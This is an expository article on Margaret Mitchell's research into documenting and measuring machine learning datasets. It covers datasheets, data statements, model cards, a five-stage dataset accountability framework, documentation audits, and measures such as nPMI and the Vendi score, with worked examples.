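# Margaret Mitchell's research on documenting and measuring machine learning datasets

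## Training data and how Mitchell came to study it, 2015 to 2021

Margaret Mitchell is a computer scientist who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence, particularly the data AI systems learn from. She holds a doctorate from the University of Aberdeen and, according to a biography from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, has published more than 100 papers on subjects including computer vision and assistive technology. She founded and co-led the Ethical AI group at Google, and since 2021 she has worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. With various co-authors, she has argued that developers should document how they made a dataset, measure what it contains, and be accountable to the people whose words and pictures are in it.

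### What training data is and why it matters

A machine learning model learns its behaviour mostly from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that someone wrote. During training, software repeatedly gives the model an example, compares its output with the output the developers want, and adjusts the model's many internal numbers to reduce the difference. These examples make up the training dataset. For a language model, the examples are text, and the task is to predict a piece of that text from what comes before or around it. In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) compared training to pressing dough into a mould.

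In her testimony, Mitchell also distinguishes kinds of data that companies tend to conflate. Pre-training data is the bulk of what a model learns from. Fine-tuning data is a smaller set that developers add afterwards to suit the model to a particular task. Developers use validation data to check the model during training and test data to check it afterwards. They keep the test examples out of the training set because a model could otherwise score well by memorising the answers. The distinction matters because a company that says it is open about its "training data" may mean only the fine-tuning set, leaving most of the data that shaped the model undisclosed.

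*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) describes a program that rated restaurant reviews as positive or negative. It scored reviews of Mexican restaurants lower than reviews of other restaurants with similar star ratings. Nobody had programmed it to do this. The program used numerical representations of words derived from a much larger body of text, in which "Mexican" was associated with negative words. The data reflected a prejudice that its writers already held. Systems can also work poorly for people who are unlike those in their data. Speech recognisers, for example, work better for speakers who resemble the ones in the training recordings. Test data determines which of these problems developers can find. If a test set has no children's speech, a good score is no evidence that the system recognises children's speech.

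Mitchell argues that if a training set contains pictures of children, or instructions for building bombs, developers should expect that the model can produce something similar. She acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether a model can also produce things unlike anything in its data.

### The explosion photographs and the move to Google

Mitchell came to this view through her work at Microsoft, where around 2014 she was developing software that described images in words, partly to help blind people. The neural networks that made this possible needed far more data than earlier methods, and like many of her colleagues she took it from blogs, social media and online photo albums. In 2015 she gave the system a Flickr album of the Buncefield fire, a huge explosion at an oil storage terminal in England that injured dozens of people. The system commented on how great it was. Mitchell attributed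 this to a bias towards positive sentiment in the training data.

She had told a similar story in a 2018 TED talk, *How we can build AI to help humans, not hurt us*. In that version, the photographs show a house burning down, and the system calls the view "amazing" and "spectacular". She explained the response more fully in the talk. Most of the images she had used were happy ones, because people mostly share pictures of things they enjoyed. "When was the last time you saw a selfie at a funeral?" she asked. The system had picked up on the bright reds and yellows and had learned to associate striking pictures with enthusiastic remarks.

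This is a single anecdote, and neither telling includes a comparison with a system trained on gloomier albums, so it illustrates the mechanism better than it proves it. The explanation is plausible, though. If it is right, every photograph in such a collection could have an accurate and sincere caption, and a developer who checked the examples one at a time would never find the fault, which would lie in which photographs people had chosen to post.

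The obvious remedy is to collect more. Mitchell joined Google in 2016 and began to study data biases there, and she came away thinking that larger collections mostly repeated the skews of smaller ones. She reports this as experience and gives no figures, but the arithmetic is on her side as long as the source stays the same. Suppose one shared photograph in a thousand shows a disaster. Ten thousand photographs will contain about ten disasters, and ten million will contain about ten thousand, and the proportion has not moved. (The bigger set does offer more disasters to learn from in absolute terms, which is a real argument for size. It does nothing for the balance.)

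At Google, Mitchell started the Ethical AI team and hired the computer scientist Timnit Gebru to lead it with her. Mitchell says their work was difficult because the company gave promotions and raises to people who launched things, and forethought didn't count as a launch. So she looked for a way to turn careful practice into something a team could release.

### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

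Mitchell and her colleagues released the model card, one of three kinds of document that researchers proposed in 2018. The other two, the data statement and the datasheet, describe datasets and were proposed by other researchers.

Bender and Friedman designed the data statement to document language datasets. Surveys of two conferences had found that 33% to 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English. A full data statement gives the reasons for choosing the texts, the variety of language, the situation in which people spoke or wrote, the genre and topic, and the quality of any recordings. It also gives the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social position of the speakers and of the people who labelled the data. A short version of 60 to 100 words goes into each paper that uses the dataset.

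One of their worked examples covers labels that other researchers had given to about 19,000 tweets to study the automatic detection of hate speech. The statement's section on why the texts were chosen records that the collectors searched Twitter for contentious terms. They took their first terms from feminist groups on Facebook, added more by intuition, and then collected the timelines of some people who used the terms a lot. This entry shows developers that the tweets are not a cross-section of abuse on Twitter, which they could not tell from the tweets alone. A detector trained on them may well miss abuse in a different vocabulary. The format has since grown, and the schema in McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, has separate headings for limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance.

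In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed a form meant to suit any dataset. Mitchell was not an author, but she is among the many people they thank. The idea came from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The questions fall into seven groups: why someone made the dataset and who paid for it, what it contains, how the makers collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what people should and should not use it for, how the makers will distribute it, and who will maintain it.

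The authors spent about a year revising the questions, partly with product teams at two large American technology companies. Teams tended to skip the legal and ethical questions when they were grouped under one heading, so the authors spread them through the other groups. After advice from outside lawyers, they replaced direct questions about regulatory compliance with factual ones. They also reworded questions that invited a simple yes or no. They did not want software to fill in the form, because one purpose of it is to make the creators think about what they are doing while they can still change it.

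The main example is a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people that researchers released in 2007 for work on face recognition. One question is whether these people consented to the collection and use of their data. The answer is "No", followed by an explanation that the pictures had already appeared in the news. Another entry records that the collection is 77.5% male and 83.5% White, with only 1.57% aged 20 or under. This entry shows anyone planning to use a face recogniser on schoolchildren that a good score on this dataset is weak evidence that it will work for them.

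Other researchers, not the dataset's creators, published those percentages in 2014, seven years after the release, based on the guesses of crowd workers who looked at the photographs. The datasheet's answer on whether anyone had conducted an ethical review is "Unknown". Yet Gebru and colleagues had picked this dataset largely because its creators had documented it unusually well. If the record of a fairly small and well-kept dataset has gaps when someone returns to it, the records of most others will be worse. One response is to document a dataset as the work on it proceeds. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020), which Mitchell co-wrote, turns this into a five-stage procedure.

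*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone who releases a trained model should publish a model card with it. The card is one or two pages long and has nine sections: basic details, intended use, the factors that may affect performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The central requirement is that developers report results separately for different groups of people and for combinations of groups.

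The reason for looking at combinations of characteristics comes from a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women it hired were White secretaries and the Black people it hired were men in the factories, so averages for race and sex separately hid how the company treated Black women.

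"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities. The model had a higher false negative rate for men as a whole, meaning that it missed a larger share of their smiles. For older men, it had a much higher false discovery rate, meaning that a much larger share of its "smiling" verdicts were wrong. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both problems. The paper concludes that the model may suit an application that picks out fun moments from an album, but may be a poor choice for a diverse group of users.

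Model cards require little detail about training data, however. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that data may be proprietary or under a confidentiality agreement, and in that case they asked only for basic facts, such as how groups are distributed in it. Their second example, a card for a model that scores online comments for "toxicity", lists the training data as proprietary but including comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*. They intended a card to accompany a datasheet or data statement, and without one, readers learn much more about how a model behaves than about why. They also acknowledged that a card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and recommended outside audits in addition to cards.

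### Documentation debt

All three formats depend on somebody being able to find out the answers, which was getting harder by 2021. In March of that year, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) set out the risks of ever larger language models. Mitchell is the fourth author, under the pseudonym Shmargaret Shmitchell. The paper gives the size of the training data behind recent models as 16 gigabytes for Google's BERT in 2019, 570 for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and 745 for Google's Switch-C in 2021. At six characters per word and 250 words per minute, a person reading nonstop would need about 20 years to read BERT's training data and more than 900 to read Switch-C's.

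"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that datasets become harder to understand as they grow, and that developers need to understand them because internet text overrepresents dominant viewpoints and encodes biases that can harm marginalised groups. Developers who collect data first and postpone documenting it incur what the paper calls "documentation debt", in which their datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. The paper recommends budgeting for curation and documentation at the start of a project, and creating datasets only as large as the developers can sufficiently document.

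That last recommendation is much more demanding than a datasheet, because it limits how much data anyone may collect to what they can document. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that transformers, the type of network behind these models, had kept improving with more data. A developer who collects only what the team can document may therefore end up with a weaker model than a competitor who collects more. Bender and colleagues in effect reply that the gains are worth less than they appear, because high benchmark scores can mislead and the harms fall on the people who benefit least. This argument will not persuade readers who value the gains more highly.

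Another objection is that nobody documents a dataset by reading all of it. Software can count and sample, and Mitchell's later work on data measurements develops this approach. But counting afterwards cannot reveal why a collector chose one source over another, or whether the writers agreed to the use of their text. Gebru and colleagues had already conceded that there is often no way to obtain demographic details or ask for consent from people whose data comes from websites and social media. That information may be impossible to recover for a dataset of any size, and a documentation budget helps only if developers spend it before they collect the data.

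### From Google to Hugging Face

By the time the paper came out, neither Mitchell nor Gebru was at Google. According to Tech Brew's October 2021 interview, *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan*, the company fired them within three months of each other after disagreements over the paper. Google disputes this. According to TIME, the company says that it dismissed Mitchell for violating its code of conduct and that Gebru resigned.

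After some months as a consultant, Mitchell joined Hugging Face in August 2021 and took charge of data governance for BigScience, a collaboration of universities and other organisations on a language model. She told Tech Brew that she wanted documentation for datasets and models to become the norm within a year, so that leaving it out would seem strange. She named Facebook, Salesforce, Nvidia and OpenAI among the companies that had started to use model cards. Her more ambitious hope, over five years, was that people could contest how models and datasets represent them.

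The first hope has only partly come true. Model cards became common. *What's documented in AI* (2024) analysed 32,000 of them and found that they had a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But in a June 2026 interview (Satyanarayana, *Timnit Gebru*, 2026), Gebru, who helped to invent these forms of documentation, listed appropriate documentation among the basic practices that her field was still not following. She offered no count. Mitchell remains at Hugging Face, and the programme for *Curating Minds*, her keynote at the 2026 RecSys conference on recommender systems, lists her as researcher and Chief Ethics Scientist.

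## The 2021 proposal to document every stage of a dataset's development

Anyone who fills in a datasheet after the dataset is finished has to rely on memory to explain the decisions behind it. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, which Ben Hutchinson, Mitchell and six colleagues at Google presented in March 2021, proposes that teams write a separate document at each stage of the work, while the people making the decisions still know their reasons. The authors call these documents "accounts" because others can use them to hold the team accountable.

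### Why datasets get so little care

The proposal starts by comparing datasets to infrastructure. Many people rely on a widely used dataset, much as many houses rely on one water main, and hardly anyone thinks about it until something goes wrong. Problems can go unnoticed for years. Researchers built ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in the late 2000s, and according to Hutchinson and colleagues, nobody identified some of its problems until 2019.

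The authors also try to explain the neglect. Researchers win recognition by building a model that beats earlier models on a benchmark, a shared dataset used for comparison. In their papers, they explain in detail how the models differ but treat the dataset as a given. The people who collected and labelled the data get little credit, so they have little reason to record how they did it. Without a record, other researchers cannot see how much judgement the work took, and they value it even less. The authors cite other work to support this "vicious circle" but do not measure it. If they are right, a better form will not help much unless people get credit for filling it in.

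Their other premise is that making a dataset is a kind of engineering. A dataset is a simplified model of reality that someone builds for a purpose, so nobody can judge its quality without knowing that purpose. Software engineers write down what they need, then plan, build, test and maintain it, and each stage has an owner. Hutchinson and colleagues apply the same stages to data and expect teams to go through them more than once.

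### The five documents

| Stage | Document | Main questions | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements analysis | Requirements specification | Who needs this data, and for what? What properties should it have? | Requirements owner, stakeholders, reviewer |
| Design | Design document | Would an existing dataset do? How will the team meet the requirements, and at what cost to other aims? | Design owner, subject experts, reviewer |
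| Implementation | Implementation diary | How did the team carry out the design, and why that way? What happened that nobody expected? | Implementation owner, people who create and label the data |
| Testing | Testing report | Does the dataset meet its requirements? Is it safe to use? | Data scientist, adversarial tester |
| Maintenance | Maintenance plan | How will the team notice stale data and fix errors? | Maintainer, funder, people who report errors or contest the data |

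In a hypothetical example, a city wants software that finds wheelchair ramps in street photographs, so that a route planner can avoid kerbs without them. The team first talks to wheelchair users, several of whom travel to work before sunrise in winter. The owner of the requirements therefore writes that at least 10% of the photographs must show streets in the dark, and gives the reason. The proposal's template also has an entry for uses the data is *not* meant for, where the team rules out identifying pedestrians. Another entry covers how the team settled conflicts between stakeholders. There the team records that the city's finance office wanted only daytime pictures, because they are cheaper, and was overruled.

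The design document describes how the team will meet the requirements. Sending the camera car out after dark on one shift in ten, for example, is a design decision that serves the requirement "10% at night". The authors want teams to keep requirements and design separate, partly because people who already have a dataset in mind tend to write requirements that fit it. The team also has to look for existing datasets and explain why they are unsuitable. The authors suggest that anyone adapting the template ask, "what questions would you dread being asked?"

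During collection, the team keeps a diary. Hutchinson and colleagues compare it to comments in code, which are most useful for explaining why the programmer did something, since the code itself shows what they did. In the third week, the driver notes that he has swapped most of the night shifts for day shifts because the street lights flare in the lens. The labellers note that they decided to count a ramp with a van parked in front of it as a ramp. Each entry takes a minute to write, and without them the team would struggle to reconstruct either decision a year later.

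In *requirements testing*, someone then compares the dataset with the written requirements, ideally reaching a pass or a fail. The team has 50,000 photographs, and 2,000 of them, or 4%, show streets in the dark. The dataset fails the 10% requirement, and the team goes back to collection. If it keeps every picture it has, it needs another 3,334 night pictures to reach 10%, because each new picture also adds to the total. If the specification had asked for "a good range of lighting", the dataset could hardly have failed. According to the paper, when a tester cannot get a clear pass or fail, the requirement may be unclear.

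In *adversarial testing*, the tester acts as an attacker and looks for harms the dataset could cause that are not on the list. She might find problems that counting night pictures would miss. For example, nearly every ramp in the photographs might have yellow paving, so a detector could learn to look for yellow and miss the plain concrete ramps in poorer districts. The photographs might also show recognisable people going into a clinic.

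Both kinds of test follow from a rule the authors borrow from structural engineering, which is to treat datasets as "guilty until proven innocent". People who want to use a dataset must show that it is fit for the purpose before using it. The rule works better as a way to decide who has to produce the evidence than as a literal standard of proof, since no set of tests can rule out every fault. The testing report template has a section for listing requirements that nobody tested and explaining why, which makes it harder for a team to present an omission as a success.

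The maintenance plan covers what happens after release. Because the city keeps digging up its kerbs, the plan sets out who will photograph them again, how often, and who will pay. It also explains how a resident can report an error. Hutchinson and colleagues argue that a team cannot afford to create a dataset if it can neither afford the upkeep nor accept the risks of neglecting it.

Someone writing a datasheet at the end could truthfully state that 4% of the photographs show streets in the dark, and readers would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong. The earlier documents show that the team meant to have 10%, who wanted it and why, and how the night shifts disappeared. If the city runs out of money and releases the dataset at 4% anyway, the documents record that too. A conscientious author could put all this in a datasheet, which includes questions about purpose and collection,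 but she would be writing from memory when everyone else wants to release the dataset.

The team could still cheat by changing the requirement to 4% after the test. The template includes a list of changes and a grid for signatures, so a reviewer who checked them could catch the edit. A pass would show only that the team had met its own target, not that 10% was enough.

### What the framework leaves open

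Hutchinson and colleagues describe accountability as having three phases. First, the people responsible provide information. Next, a "forum", meaning whoever is entitled to an answer, discusses it and asks for more. Finally, the forum imposes consequences. The paper is mainly about the first phase. The authors briefly discuss audits and public consultation and set legal liability aside, but nobody in their framework clearly has the power to stop the city from releasing its ramp detector at 4%. An outsider may never see the documents unless the organisation publishes them or a law requires it to.

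The paper also reports no trial, so it doesn't show how long the five documents take to write or whether they prevent mistakes. The authors call for more empirical evaluation of the costs and benefits. Based on research on software, they expect the biggest benefit to come during maintenance, when people have forgotten things or left.

An obvious objection is that five documents take more work to write than one. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who also answered questions from a datasheet. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, they had no process that made documentation a daily practice, and they left information in slide decks and in files written for other purposes. They paid much more attention to whether they could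 use a dataset for a task than to whether they should. They did see benefits in documentation, such as helping new employees settle in faster and complying with the law, but most of those benefits go to other people later, not to the person who makes the dataset and writes the documentation. Interviews with 14 people at one company cannot establish how common this is, but the findings fit the vicious circle. They also suggest that documentation would add less work than it seems, because teams already write down much of this information, though in places where others are unlikely to find it.

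### Do people write the documentation?

In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) counted the dataset cards, the platform's standard form of documentation, on Hugging Face in March 2023, 17 months after Mitchell told Tech Brew about her one-year goal for documentation. Of 24,065 datasets, 14,011 had a file for a card, but 6,578 of those files were empty. The remaining 7,433 datasets with some text on their cards made up 30.9% of the total.

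Most datasets had no documentation, but the 7,433 that had some accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with a card, 86.0% had all five recommended sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. This does not show that a good card attracts users, since people may document datasets more carefully when they expect others to use them. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

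Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, found a similar imbalance in work that first appeared in 2023. They took 25 popular datasets from each of four websites, including Hugging Face, and checked each dataset's page for a list of items based largely on the datasheet. Very few pages had more than half of the items. About 95% described earlier uses of the data, but only 2% listed uses to avoid, and the sections on how the data was collected and processed were the least complete. Results also varied widely by website. All the pages on two of the sites gave the licence or terms of use, compared with 48% on Hugging Face. People evidently provide information more often when the site gives them a field for it.

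The most detailed recent evidence comes from *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, October 2026), which examined 602 papers that introduce datasets, mostly popular ones on Hugging Face. It checked each paper for the 30 fields of Croissant, a standard machine-readable format for describing datasets. The average paper documented 19.2 of them. More than 90% discussed limitations, far more than the dataset cards of 2023 would suggest, although researchers write papers, but not cards, for reviewers. Fewer than 25% stated when the data was collected. A language model filled in the fields, and people checked its work for only 102 of the papers, which averaged 21.7 fields.

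Other recent audits find bigger gaps, though they measure different things. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that 62 of 172 datasets about students and teaching (36%) had no data dictionary or similar documentation, so a user might have to guess what a column meant. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that only 39.35% of automatically generated lists of what goes into models on Hugging Face included any information about datasets. *VIDS* (2026) gave four public medical imaging datasets an average score of 29%, and 8% for records of where the data and labels came from. The *VIDS* result is weak evidence because it graded old datasets against its own new standard, which requires much of the information to be machine-readable.

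Mitchell hoped that leaving out a dataset's documentation would come to seem strange, but this was still far from true by the time she had in mind. It has since happened in some places. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required a Croissant file with its "responsible AI" fields for every dataset submitted in 2026. Leaving out the documentation would now be strange there, though it is still normal elsewhere.

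Models have been better documented. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1,247,149 model cards on Hugging Face, although some models had none and the median card was about 238 words. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture and evaluation, while about 60% mentioned unsuitable uses. Model cards are now common, but the typical card contains much less than the one Mitchell and her colleagues designed.

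### Documentation at web scale

Hugging Face hosted 570,802 datasets on 1 December 2025, almost 24 times as many as in March 2023, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). People will not write five careful documents for each of them, and not every dataset needs all five. A student's practice upload can do without a maintenance plan, and a small share of datasets gets most of the use.

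The size of a single dataset is less of an obstacle than it seems. A requirement for 10% night pictures is just as short for 50 billion photographs as for 50,000, and for either collection a random sample of 2,000 would usually give the true share to within about one percentage point. But the number of different groups in a collection does grow with its size. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) gives the example of XTREMESPEECH, whose data statement is otherwise exemplary but describes the collection as a whole. The part from Kenya had a kappa of 0.13. Kappa measures how far labels agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so those labels were close to worthless, and the general description would not have revealed this to a user. A requirement for a minimum kappa *in each language* would have caught the problem. However, a collection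 from the web may contain hundreds of languages, and somebody has to find people who can check each one.

Software can do some of the writing. Arda and colleagues tested 24 systems that read a dataset's paper and fill in the Croissant fields, and the best scored 0.71 out of 1. It left blank only 2.4% of the responsible-AI fields that a paper documented, though it often got the details wrong. Stronger models will probably do better, but they can only extract what someone wrote. If the driver never noted why the night shifts stopped, no model can find the reason in the paper, and a guess would be worse than a blank. Automation therefore makes an implementation diary more useful, because the notes made at the time can be rough and software can turn them into a tidy form later.

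### Do engineers notice more when they have a datasheet?

Boyd (2020) tested this directly in an experiment reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* and in a 2021 article. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a fictional jewellery chain's plan to recognise repeat thieves and "suspicious behaviour" on camera, along with 171 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data. She had deliberately chosen a skewed set, in which about 71% of the pictures appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, assigned at random, also received a datasheet. Everyone thought aloud for up to about 25 minutes while working out what to do, and Boyd recorded whether they raised an ethical problem before she asked them any questions.

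Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet did so, compared with four of the 12 without. This is encouraging, but the groups were so small that, even if the datasheet had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The engineers' comments are more persuasive than the count. Boyd had worried that nobody would read the datasheet, but ten of the 11 did, and four raised their first concern while reading it. One engineer had brushed off the questions about privacy with jokes, but began to feel uncomfortable about the task after reading that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. In the interviews afterwards, four engineers, all of whom had the datasheet, considered looking for a different dataset.

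Asking directly about ethical or legal issues also worked and took much less effort. When Boyd did this, every engineer without a datasheet who had not yet named an issue named one. The only participant who never named an issue had a datasheet but had not opened it. The timing may have helped both groups notice issues, because the sessions took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when race and policing were constantly in the news.

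Boyd's datasheet also contained an unusually frank description of the source website's users, who were mostly male and white, and noted that the people in the pictures had not necessarily agreed to their publication. By contrast, Rondina and colleagues found information about consent for only 5% of the datasets about people that they checked. An engineer who opens a typical dataset card learns what the files contain and how to load them, and Boyd's experiment gives little reason to expect that this would make anyone think carefully about the data.

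## Measuring what a dataset contains and what a model will learn from it, 2020 to 2026

A datasheet contains only what its writers knew and chose to include. Anyone with the dataset can also count things in it, and from 2020 Mitchell worked with several groups of co-authors on what to count and how to interpret the counts. She came to hope that developers who measured their data well enough could predict a model's behavior before training it.

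### The first measures

In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) proposed ways to score sets of pictures, such as image search results. They used "heterogeneity" for variety of any kind and "diversity" for variety in characteristics linked to social power, such as gender and race. A page of shoes in forty colours is heterogeneous but not diverse in this sense. To calculate diversity, someone first sets a target for each group, such as an equal share or its share of the population. The score rises as the pictures get closer to the targets, so it depends heavily on who sets them.

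A set of pictures can score well on this measure and still represent people poorly. Mitchell and her co-authors give the example of pictures for "construction worker" that include several genders and skin colours. The men are at work on modern sites, while the women appear as historical nostalgia, toys or clip art. The researchers therefore added a second measure, inclusion, which is how well the pictures represent the particular person looking at them.

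They tested both measures by asking people online to compare sets of pictures for eight occupations, and got 491 valid responses. Sets built to be both diverse and inclusive scored highest on both qualities, and sets built to be neither scored lowest. But respondents rated the "diverse but not inclusive" sets as more inclusive than diverse, so the two terms seem to be less distinct in ordinary usage than in the definitions.

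*Measuring Model Biases in the Absence of Ground Truth* (Aka, Burke and colleagues, 2021), which Mitchell co-authored, examined the associations a classifier learns between labels. It used Open Images, a collection of millions of photographs with nearly 20,000 possible labels, to find which labels a classifier gave more often alongside "woman" than alongside "man". Nobody had to check whether the labels were right, because the method measured associations rather than accuracy.

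Which labels ranked highest depended heavily on the statistic. Two of the measures that Mitchell and her colleagues tried had only seven labels in common among their top 100. Some measures picked out only common labels, and others gave high ranks to labels so rare that a few pictures could decide the ranking. The team preferred normalized pointwise mutual information (nPMI), which picked out both "Long Hair", with 56,832 pictures, and "Dido Flip", a hairstyle with 140.

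In November 2021, Hugging Face put nPMI and several simpler calculations into a free program that people could use without writing code. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Data Measurements Tool* (2021) describes an early version that covered a handful of popular English text datasets. The tool counted duplicates and missing values, showed text lengths, and grouped similar sentences. Because comparing every word with every other word is slow, the developers calculated nPMI only for a list of identity terms about gender and sexual orientation, so users could find stereotypes only about the groups on the list.

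### What counts as a data measurement

Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Data*, argued that researchers in different fields were already doing this kind of work under different names, such as "quality criteria" and "intrinsic metrics", often without citing one another. They proposed treating it as one task. By their definition, a data measurement has three features:

- It gives the size of some property of the data.
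- People calculate it from what the data consists of.
- It is made up of units, such as words or pixels, or derived from them.

The number of words in a dataset is a simple case, since more text gives a higher number. Average sentence length is a derived measurement, just as density in physics is derived from mass and volume. The definition leaves out much of what a datasheet covers, such as consent.

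Mitchell and her co-authors give three uses for measurements. Developers can use them while building a dataset, for example to decide whether to keep collecting from a source. They can also use them to document a finished dataset and compare it with others, which a tester also needs to do for the testing report in the 2021 framework. Finally, they can measure a model's output as a dataset, as Aka and her co-authors had done with the classifier's labels.

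The measurements fall into five families:

| Family | What it describes | One measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two items are | Levenshtein distance: the fewest single-character changes that turn one string into the other | "Colour" and "color" are 1 apart, so small distances can reveal near-copies |
| Density | How crowded the data is around an item | Nearest-neighbour density: the average similarity between an item and those closest to it | A recipe among court rulings scores low and stands out |
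| Diversity | How varied the items are | Vendi score: the number of completely different items that would be equally varied | Ten copies of a sentence score 1, and ten sentences with nothing in common score 10 |
| Tendency | The overall pattern of the data | Fit to Zipf's law, under which the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on | A poor fit can reveal leftover web-page code |
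| Association | Which things occur together | nPMI | "Smile" may occur with "woman" more often than chance predicts |

### An association score, step by step

The formula for nPMI is:

nPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / (−ln p(x, y))

Here p(x) is the share of texts that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The numerator compares how often x and y occur together with how often they would by chance. Dividing by the denominator puts the result on a scale from −1, when x and y never occur together, to 1, when they always do.

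Suppose a dataset has 10,000 picture captions, of which 500 contain "smile", 1,000 contain "woman" and 2,000 contain "man". If the words were unrelated, "smile" and "woman" would appear together in about 50 captions. They appear together in 200, which is four times as many and 0.02 of the dataset. The score is ln 4 divided by −ln 0.02, or 1.39 / 3.91, which is about 0.35. "Smile" and "man" appear together in 100 captions, the number expected if they were unrelated, so their score is 0.

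The division keeps rare words from ranking too high. If "corsage" appeared in just two captions, both of which mentioned a woman, it would score 2.30 without the division and outrank "smile" at 1.39. The division lowers its score to 0.27, which puts it below "smile".

The gap between 0.35 and 0 shows that these captions mention smiling unusually often when they mention a woman, and at the ordinary rate when they mention a man. The women in the pictures may smile more, or the people who wrote the captions may comment on a woman's smile and ignore a man's. Someone would have to look at the pictures to find out why the gap exists. The calculation also does not account for meaning, so "a woman refuses to smile" counts as a match. Nobody can tell from the gap alone whether a model trained on the captions will copy the pattern, exaggerate it or lose it.

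"Measuring Data" gives "woman" and "smile" as an example of a stereotype that nPMI can identify, citing the study of Open Images. In that study, "Smile" is among the 15 labels most skewed towards women by difference in percentages, but it isn't in the top 15 by nPMI. The pair may still have a high nPMI score, but a developer who read only the top of the nPMI list would miss it.

### Measures that depend on another model

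Counting words in captions requires only the captions, but many other measures require a second model to estimate how similar two items are. Mitchell and colleagues regard this dependence as one of the most important technical limits of the approach.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts the way ecologists count species to measure a dataset's diversity. The user first chooses a way to score the similarity of each pair of items from 0 to 1. One option is to have a model turn each item into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compare the lists. Software then arranges the similarities in a grid, divides them by the number of items and calculates the grid's eigenvalues, which add up to 1. The score is the exponential of the eigenvalues' entropy, so it is high when they are even and low when one dominates.

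For two items with similarity s, the weights are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If an embedding model puts the similarity at 0.5, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the score is 1.75. If another model puts it at 0.9, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05, and the score is 1.22. The same two items therefore look almost like two different things with the first model and like near-copies with the second.

Friedman and Dieng's own results show how much the choice can matter. They took sets of five captions that different people had written for the same photograph, and compared them by the runs of words they shared. The average score was 4.88 out of 5, so the captions counted as almost completely different. Comparing them by meaning would measure a different kind of diversity, and would presumably give a much lower score, since all five describe one picture.

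Scores are therefore comparable between datasets only if everyone uses the same outside model. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a standard model would solve only part of the problem, because its biases would affect everyone's results. For example, an embedding model that had seen little Swahili might place unrelated Swahili sentences close together, making the Swahili text look repetitive. The score could then mislead researchers who use it to find out who is poorly represented.

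*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2024) extends "Measuring Data" to how people appear in large collections of text and images. As a modest but sensible precaution, it includes an entry for whether each analysis uses the data directly or relies on another model's guess, such as an estimate of a person's age in a photograph. Nearly all of the image analyses rely on guesses.

### Whether a number measures what its name suggests

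Even a calculation that uses no outside model can measure the wrong thing. Social scientists say a measure has *construct validity* if it captures the concept it is supposed to capture. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought this idea into the debate about fair algorithms.

One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but needs are hard to measure, so they predicted costs instead. Black patients had less access to care and therefore cost less than equally ill white patients, so even perfect cost predictions would have understated Black patients' needs. In one such system, only 18% of the patients selected for extra care were Black.

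Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to catch such errors. Researchers can check whether a measure agrees with other good measures of the same concept, whether it varies with something that should be irrelevant, and whether it predicts what the concept should predict. A measure can pass each check to a greater or lesser degree, and passing one does not establish that it is valid.

Diversity is an obvious candidate for such checks. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets that their creators presented as more diverse. The creators explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of cases. Several claimed diverse weather, but one sorted weather into nine categories and another into three. In 48.5% of cases, the creators evaluated the dataset by training a model on it and reporting the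 model's performance, which may improve for reasons unrelated to diversity.

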